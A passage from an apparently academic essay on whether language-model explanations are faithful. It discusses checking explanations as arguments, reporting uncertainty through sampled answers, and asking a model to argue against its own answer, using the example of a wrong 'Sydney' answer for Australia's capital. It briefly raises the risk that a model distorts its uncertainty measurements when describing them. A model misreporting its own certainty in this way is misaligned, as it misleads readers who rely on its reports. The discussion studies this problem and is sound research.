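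The test has another weakness for short factual questions. It can only change the prompt, but the reasons in the explanation often come from the model's weights and don't appear in the question. If a model claims that Sydney is the capital of Australia because parliament meets there, the question contains no words about parliament to remove.

### The best case for explanations

Despite these problems, explanations may be useful if people treat them as arguments to check. An explanation can help a reader spot a wrong answer even if it doesn't describe how the model produced that answer. For example, a model might say that Australia's capital is Sydney because Parliament House is there, even if it chose "Sydney" for an unrelated reason. The reader can still look up Parliament House, find that it is in Canberra and reject the answer. This works for both confident and uncertain errors, if the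 reader has a source and takes the time to use it.

Herrewijnen and colleagues make a similar proposal. In medicine, for example, a model could set out the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. They also insist that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. That seems right when someone uses the explanation to learn about the model, as in an audit of its decisions, but too strict for a doctor who checks each piece of evidence against the patient's records, because the evidence can be sound even if it played no part in the model's choice.

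Another of their suggestions could help with certainty directly. Software could measure uncertainty with an established method, and the model could then put the result into words. For example, the system might sample ten answers and report that six were Sydney and four were Canberra, rather than ask the model to introspect. It could also reword the question several ways and report whether the answer changed. This would give the reader evidence of what the model does on other occasions.

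Such a report still wouldn't identify the type, because a reader who doesn't know the right answer would see only disagreement. The model could also distort the measurements when it describes them, so Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend fixed output formats and a separate check. The numbers alone may often be enough. Participants in the fact-checking study who saw only a percentage responded to the model's certainty at least as well as those who also read an explanation of it.

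Asking a model for arguments both for and against its answer might bring out knowledge that a one-sided explanation can't. Requesting the case against "Sydney" changes the prompt, so it works a little like the re-elicitation test. If the model's weights contain the right answer, the objections might include "Canberra" and facts that support it. Otherwise, the model can only offer general doubts or invent a rival answer. Arguments for and against should therefore help more with errors despite knowledge (HK+) than with errors from missing knowledge (HK−).

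None of these experiments tested this inference, and readers would have trouble using it as a cue, because models can also invent specific objections to correct answers. In the printed integral example, V3's case against R1's correct solution lists possible slips, such as forgetting a factor of one half, and the wrong results they would give. R1 hadn't made these mistakes, but a reader would have to check the calculation to know that.
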